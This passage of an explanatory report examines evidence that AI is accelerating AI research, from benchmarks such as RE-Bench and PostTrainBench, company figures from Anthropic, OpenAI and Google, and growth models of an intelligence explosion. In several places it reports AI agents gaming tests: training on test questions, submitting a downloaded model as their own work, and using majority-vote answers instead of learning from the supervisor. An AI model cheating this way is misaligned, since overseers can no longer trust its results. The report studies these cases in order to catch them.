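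The uncertainty is so large that even a good forecast is hard to recognise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6 in March, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original guess, but it used harder tasks than Cotra had in mind.

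*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions to test how much errors in the human times could distort the trend. METR normally ignores people who failed a task. Including them makes tasks look longer, which raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR had systematically hired people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

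ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR hired better people for the harder tasks, an error that would change the result. If METR did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

The people METR hires are also new to the problem. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor and says that someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers. A 27-hour task may therefore be only a day or two of work for the person an AI company would otherwise assign to it.

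### Testing AI systems on AI research

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI systems with people on AI research. It has seven problems, such as speeding up a program for a graphics chip, or predicting from small experiments how a larger model should be set up. Each problem comes with a poor solution that scores 0 and an expert's solution that scores 1. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The best AI systems of the time scored four times as high as the people when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the AI systems.

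The AI systems tried ideas more than ten times as fast as people did, but soon stopped making progress, while people kept learning from their results. If that pattern had continued, a vast AI workforce would have been useful mainly in the first few hours of each project. The pattern seems to have changed, as Kinniment and colleagues report that AI systems now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

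PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues introduced in March 2026, tests a larger part of building a model. A newly trained language model can only continue text, and companies turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. The benchmark gives an AI agent one of these raw models, one powerful chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. The agent has to find or create training data, choose a method and run the training itself. The best agent in the paper, running Claude Opus 4.6, brought the models to an average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had released.

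The developers had far more time and computing power than the agents, which were limited to ten hours on one chip. But the agents had the advantage of preparing each model for a single test, while the developers' versions must be good at many things. That probably explains how an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small models to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a downloaded, finished model as their own. An automated laboratory would have to catch this kind of cheating, or it would treat inflated scores as real improvements.

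AI systems did better in a test that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. The problem comes from AI safety, and asks how well a weak model can teach a stronger one. Researchers use it as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. They measure success by the share of a performance gap that the method closes:

(score of the strong model taught by the weak one − score of the weak model) ÷ (best score the strong model can reach − score of the weak model)

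Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods for training a strong model with a weak model as its teacher. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach with correct answers to learn from. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 65% would close a quarter of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

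The copies worked about 800 hours in total, perhaps seven times as many as the two people would have worked at eight hours a day. They made more progress when the researchers gave each one a different starting idea. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar approaches, which supports Nathan Lambert's concern that copies of one model duplicate each other's work. Some copies tried to cheat in this test too. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model use that answer instead of learning from its teacher.

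The result carried over unevenly to other work. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems the copies hadn't worked on, but only 47% on programming problems. When Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. The copies had become very good at one small problem, but an AI company needs methods that work on its large models.

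### Choosing experiments and writing papers

Experiments need scarce computing power, so it would help to know in advance which ideas are likely to work. In June 2025, a different team that also included Wen tested whether language models can predict this, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The task was to pick which of two competing ideas from published papers had scored better on a benchmark. The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right 77% of the time. On a set of language-processing ideas that human experts also judged, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

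With this system, a laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair would pick the better one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would reduce wasted experiments, which would be especially useful if millions of AI researchers had to share a limited supply of chips. Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance in 2025, so the skill came from the extra training. The test covers only pairs of ideas that somebody already thought worth trying, and the answer is known soon after the experiment. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only that AI systems predict better than experts "in some situations".

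*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published by Chris Lu and colleagues in *Nature* in March 2026, describes a system that automates the whole research process. It proposes ideas, looks for earlier work, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper about the results. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

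This shows that a system can produce a respectable small paper without help, which few people would have expected three years earlier. It's weaker evidence that such a system can speed up AI progress. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and only one of the three papers succeeded, with a report that an idea hadn't worked. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. A company trying to improve its models needs results it can use, and most accepted papers don't provide any.

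### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran a small version of automated AI research on nanochat, his project for training a small language model from scratch, and described the result publicly. In the version he released, called autoresearch, a person writes only a page of instructions. An AI agent then edits the training program and trains a model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. A single chip can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

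Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand and thought it was in fairly good condition. He left the agent running for about two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Several corrected his oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the network that weights earlier words. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy wrote that this wasn't novel, groundbreaking research yet, but that all the leading laboratories would do it.

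The experiment was a loop only in that each trial started from the best result so far. The agent improved nanochat, which is far too weak to do research, and the agent itself stayed the same. To create the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, a company would have to find improvements that also work on its largest models, train a new model with them, and use that model for the next round. It is encouraging that the improvements also worked on a deeper network, but that network was still tiny by commercial standards.

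Repeated two-day runs are unlikely to keep saving 11% each, which would halve training time in 12 days, because the easiest improvements go first. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR model this as a robot picking apples. The robot quickly clears the lower branches, including apples people had missed, but can't reach the higher ones. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* quotes their estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the same agent again doesn't produce another week's worth. In this model, a better agent can reach higher, so progress depends on how quickly agents improve and how much is left on each higher branch.

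### When passing the test isn't enough

Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, but it can pass work that a person would reject. In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR asked four maintainers of projects in the SWE-bench benchmark to review bug fixes as they normally would, without knowing which ones came from AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions as reasons.

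The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had accepted, so Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this strictness before arriving at one half. That figure is probably too pessimistic for today's systems in ordinary use, because the AI systems tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after comments. But METR has found in separate work that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result, so the problem isn't confined to SWE-bench.

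In a 2025 experiment, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and had them list 246 real tasks. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Time spent reading fixes that were then rejected may partly explain the slowdown. After the experiment, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a reason to be careful with company productivity figures based on what employees report.

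Later results suggest that the slowdown has ended. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that returning developers had needed 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the true benefit was larger, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the ones on which it would have saved them the most time. Iyer notes that more participants also dropped out because they didn't want to work without AI. The trials would otherwise have been strong evidence about the size of the speedup, but they became less reliable as AI became more useful, so METR decided to change the design.

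AI systems still find some research tasks difficult even when the tasks have a clear answer. GPT-6 failed debugging problems that had taken experienced researchers hours or days, according to its system card (OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks). Those times are within or near the 50% horizon of 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with that horizon would still fail many tasks of that length. But the result also suggests that AI systems may find it harder to work out why an experiment went wrong than to build something that takes people equally long. If so, a horizon averaged over many kinds of task would hide the weakness.

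### Messy goals, research questions and long projects

Most tests give AI systems a precise goal and all the information they need. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, undocumented habits and a client who can't say exactly what would be good enough. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to real work and covers fields outside software. It consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. Human judges decide whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's.

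When the test was introduced, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast on this work, which no computer can score, but the best system still fails on more than half of the projects. Half of the projects took the professional less than 12 hours.

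The gap may be larger inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks instead of METR's direct measurements, which adds some error.

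Progress could still be rapid if the 33-fold gap stayed constant. The gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months, real work would be 18 months behind the tests and improving just as fast. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the test trend implies. Four months of data from one company can't establish a lasting trend. If the gap does keep widening, growth models that use METR's horizons to set their speed will predict an acceleration too early.

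In its November report, METR also tested models' judgement, including about what to study. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. METR rated evaluation designs from models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and now rates those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". These ratings are a few people's opinions, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

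Iyer argues that this kind of judgement, often called research taste, is now the main bottleneck because AI already does much of the analysis and writing. People acquire taste partly by seeing how many projects turn out. An AI system could learn the same way where experiments are short, as the system trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas did. Thousands of examples would be harder to supply for research programmes that take years, and a good outcome may owe more to luck than to the choice of question.

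Long projects combine all these difficulties. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI systems will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A horizon of three working months, or about 500 hours, is a little over four doublings from 27 hours. Those doublings would take 15 months at METR's latest rate and about 27 at the rate since 2019, so AI systems would reach that horizon between early 2028 and early 2029. Testing such a forecast in METR's usual way would mean paying several skilled people to do the same three-month project. If METR's latest rate continued, AI systems' horizons would grow by almost 80% while those people worked.

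## Observations from inside AI companies and other workplaces

Unlike controlled tests, records from inside AI companies cover ordinary research, where people still have to choose the problem and judge the answer. In principle, these records could also show whether models improve faster when AI does more of the work, but most of the figures companies publish measure only activity.

### AlphaEvolve and savings in training

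One of the earliest and clearest cases is AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in May 2025. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power that would otherwise stand idle. It also sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

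Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* mentions Google DeepMind's announcement that a model had made its own training more efficient. One operation ran 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces an operation's time by about 19%, so this operation must have accounted for only about 5% of training. The feedback loop is real but tiny, since it would take about 70 savings of 1% to halve the training time. The result is still better evidence than most later figures, because Google measured the effect on training time and used the improvements in its own systems.

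Companies have since described much larger contributions. OpenAI said in early 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving, by contrast, came from Gemini's training code, which Google's engineers had presumably already worked hard to improve.

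### Who writes the code and who decides what to write

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code that enter production. It probably understates Claude's share of those lines, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

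Anthropic's other well-known figure, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, fits the higher estimate better. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. People who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing more than before. (The comparison is rough, because one figure describes a typical engineer and the other describes the whole company.)

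Code output can grow eightfold without research growing as much. METR (2026) suggests in a July note that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. People may also be using AI to write low-stakes code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In METR's hypothetical, they produce this code more than 20 times as fast, but it is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. At 20 times the speed and a tenth of the value, an hour's work would be worth twice as much as before.

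In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Such work can inflate estimates of time saved. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

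The share of work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision may be more informative, because it indicates how much human attention the work needs. In a September 2026 report, Favaro and Wright of Anthropic put this share at 1% in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 51% in January 2027, while the S-shaped curve that forecasters often use for the spread of a technology reaches 92% by then. Two points are too few to tell which projection is right, and the remaining work is probably harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

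People still seem to make most of the decisions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic's 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, found that people usually decide what to do and Claude decides how to do it. Similarly, OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of the output of its own researchers' agents. However, OpenAI measures this in tokens, which may understate the agents' role in planning because a decision that determines a month of work may take only a sentence.

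Anthropic has also tested Claude's research decisions directly. It picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher at every step would therefore probably have made the research worse, though one that offered a second opinion might have improved it.

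### Agents' working hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measures how much its research staff use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, equivalent to roughly one agent running around the clock for each member of staff. In May, agents had still run for fewer total hours than people worked.

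Like a token count, running time doesn't measure how much the agents achieve. OpenAI also reports that, at the prices it charges customers, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. The data count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, and cover most but not all of the agents' use.

Other evidence is closer to research itself. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Staff say agents excel at solving such problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours to work on other improvements. Agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, according to an AI system that classified the sessions. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful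 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Agents may not be the only cause, because the company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal. On 7 August, new security rules restricted experiments on OpenAI's Astra models, and in the following week the chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had many other experiments waiting for chips, so agents that design more experiments may only add to the backlog.

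### Why faster coding speeds up the whole by less

Suppose AI makes 80% of a project's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, or 28 in all, so the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated work took, and s is how many times faster that work has become. The unchanged work took a fifth of the original time, so the overall speedup cannot exceed fivefold, which is the kind of limit Thorstad describes. In the 28-day version, the unchanged work already takes 71% of the time, up from 20%.

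The share p has to be a share of time, so Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code doesn't belong in the formula. If writing code took researchers 40% of their time and AI made it ten times faster, the overall speedup would be only about 1.6 times. The 26% of work that needs only high-level supervision is closer to a share of time. If those tasks once took 26% of people's time and now take none, the work as a whole goes 1.35 times as fast, or faster if AI also speeds up the other 74%.

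Anthropic says it has already run into this limit. Human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A company can respond by moving people to the slowest step or by automating that step too. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed code change, and estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The calculation with a fixed share therefore describes only one point in time, and later growth models let the share change.

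*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes worked, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers with a pull request target can split the same work into smaller requests.

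Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Amdahl's law can explain the gap between the first two figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and accounted for about 36% of the work behind a release, releases would come 1.3 times as fast. Downloads have a separate limit, since people have only so much use for new software. That limit matters less for an AI company developing a better training method, because the company will use the method itself. But it still has to test, integrate and choose what to build, which probably takes up much of the remaining 64% of the work.

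### Whether models are improving faster

Ramez Naam asked "Where's the intelligence explosion?" in the title of a September 2026 essay on the site Noahpinion. It's a natural question because if AI writes most of the code and agents run for three times as many hours as people work, the models should be improving faster. The amount of code AI writes and the hours agents run don't show whether this is happening.

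The best attempt to measure a speedup inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

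The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, though someone who looked only at its public models could see that pattern, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential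 RSI in 2027*.

The index also has the same scale problem as chess ratings. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but nobody knows whether a point near the top represents as much research as a point lower down. If it represents less, the index would speed up even if research didn't.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, compared with 1.9 times with it.

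This answers the question in Naam's title, at least for one company. AI appears to have visibly sped up progress there, by more than some experts expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But making two years of progress in one is still much slower than making years of progress in months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

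### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if models are improving twice as fast because of AI, the people who build them must have sped up by more than that. This is because models also improve as companies use more computing power to train them, and AI hasn't made that computing power grow faster. If extra compute and better software used to contribute equally to progress, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times for the software speedup.

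Better software, in turn, takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and uses a formula in which quadrupling labour only doubles progress. Making software progress two to three times faster then requires labour to be four to nine times faster. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra stresses that this means each researcher working faster, as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

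METR guessed in its July note that a researcher speedup of about 3.5 times would double the overall pace of research and development. Cotra's tenfold figure, which she calls very uncertain, is probably higher mostly because she allows for training compute and for ideas becoming harder to find. Under the rule about labour and experiments alone, 3.5 times the labour gives 1.9 times the progress.

She finds some support for it in informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models. In an earlier poll of 130 research staff, in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. There is good reason to be cautious about these estimates, because the developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had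 slowed them down.

People also give different answers to questions that sound alike. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the same ratio applied to them, their figure of 12 times would mean six to eight times the value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define more precisely what it thinks has sped up, and suggests that an outside organisation conduct the surveys.

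### Interested parties and outside checks

AI companies profit when people believe their products speed up difficult work. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in a sales article about what businesses can do with AI. In the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This statement probably deserves more weight than an advertisement, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But investors also pay more for a company whose progress is accelerating.

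The companies also have reasons to understate the acceleration. Talk of dangerous acceleration invites regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its figures at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, so the company has an incentive to prefer estimates just below that threshold.

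In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

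An earlier review found more basic problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

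Even METR's October assessment is only a partial check. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR adds that other experts might have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently.

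Standard indicators would make the companies' figures easier to compare. These might include how many hours people spend on each stage of research, what share of experiments leads to a change in the final model, and how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Companies could show the most sensitive numbers only to auditors or government officials. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, although its September report gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

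## Growth models in which AI does all the research

People still make most of the decisions, even at Anthropic, where METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before. Economists and AI forecasters use growth models to work out what would happen if AI did all the research. A growth model is a set of equations that relates the pace of progress to the amount of research being done and the progress already made. It shows which quantities determine whether an explosion would occur, but it can't establish that one will.

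### The growth equation

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology improves. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, t is time, and E is the amount of research labour at time t. The equation leaves out computing power and data, so it assumes that researchers always have enough of both.

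The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is a half, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

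(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If the workforce stays the same, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Suppose β is 1 and a fixed staff of human researchers takes a year to double the quality of software. The second doubling takes them two years, the third four, and the fourth eight, so the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls toward zero.

A growing workforce can prevent this. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that each doubling of research effort comes with λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

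r = λ/β

If r is 2, for example, and the number of researchers doubles every four years, software quality doubles every two years. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Jones suggested that technology had kept improving exponentially because better technology let the population grow, and with it the number of researchers.

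### When better software means more researchers

Better AI software doesn't create more human researchers, but it can create more AI researchers. Under full automation, with the stock of hardware fixed, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

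dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ. The growth rate is now c A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If β is larger, growth fades, though more slowly than with a fixed human staff. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for acceleration and fading, "foom" and "fizzle".

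Ord uses r for something else, the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this exponent γ (gamma), which avoids using r for two quantities. γ is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1, and in that case A becomes infinite at a finite date in the continuous equation.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the same argument without calculus. If each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the one before, a workforce that has also doubled finishes it sooner. When each doubling takes x times as much work as the one before, r is 1/log₂ x. An x of 1.5 gives an r of 1.7, and an x of 3 gives an r of 0.63. The boundary is at x = 2, where r is 1.

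Progress can be fast when full automation begins, whether or not it then accelerates. Eth and Davidson suppose, mainly for illustration, that the huge new workforce doubles software quality in its first month. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months, roughly comparable to their estimate of a year's progress today from software and hardware together.

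In a more extreme case, software doubles in the first three days and r is 0.9. The first year then contains about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at the current rate. The second year contains a year and a half's worth, and the third contains one year's worth. So a large enough jump at the start could compress years of progress into months even if r is below 1 and progress slows from the first day.

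### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from past progress in three fields of AI research. These values give an r of 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone currently takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability. For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

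4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If λ is half as large, at 0.70, and everything else stays the same, r is 0.69 and each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 (months) | Total (months) | Length if r = 0.69 (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
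| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 36 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 66 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 111 |

After 17 months, software in the first case is about 500 times as good as at the start, and progress is ten times as fast. In the second case, software is eight times as good and progress is about half as fast.

With an r of 1.39, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the equation must fail by then, and the 17-month result is close to that point. The pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it reaches ten times the starting pace when a tenth of the 19 months is left. Chan and colleagues don't expect infinite progress. They point out that researchers have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

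The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising because it is well above Jones's maximum of 1. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r at 1.39, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

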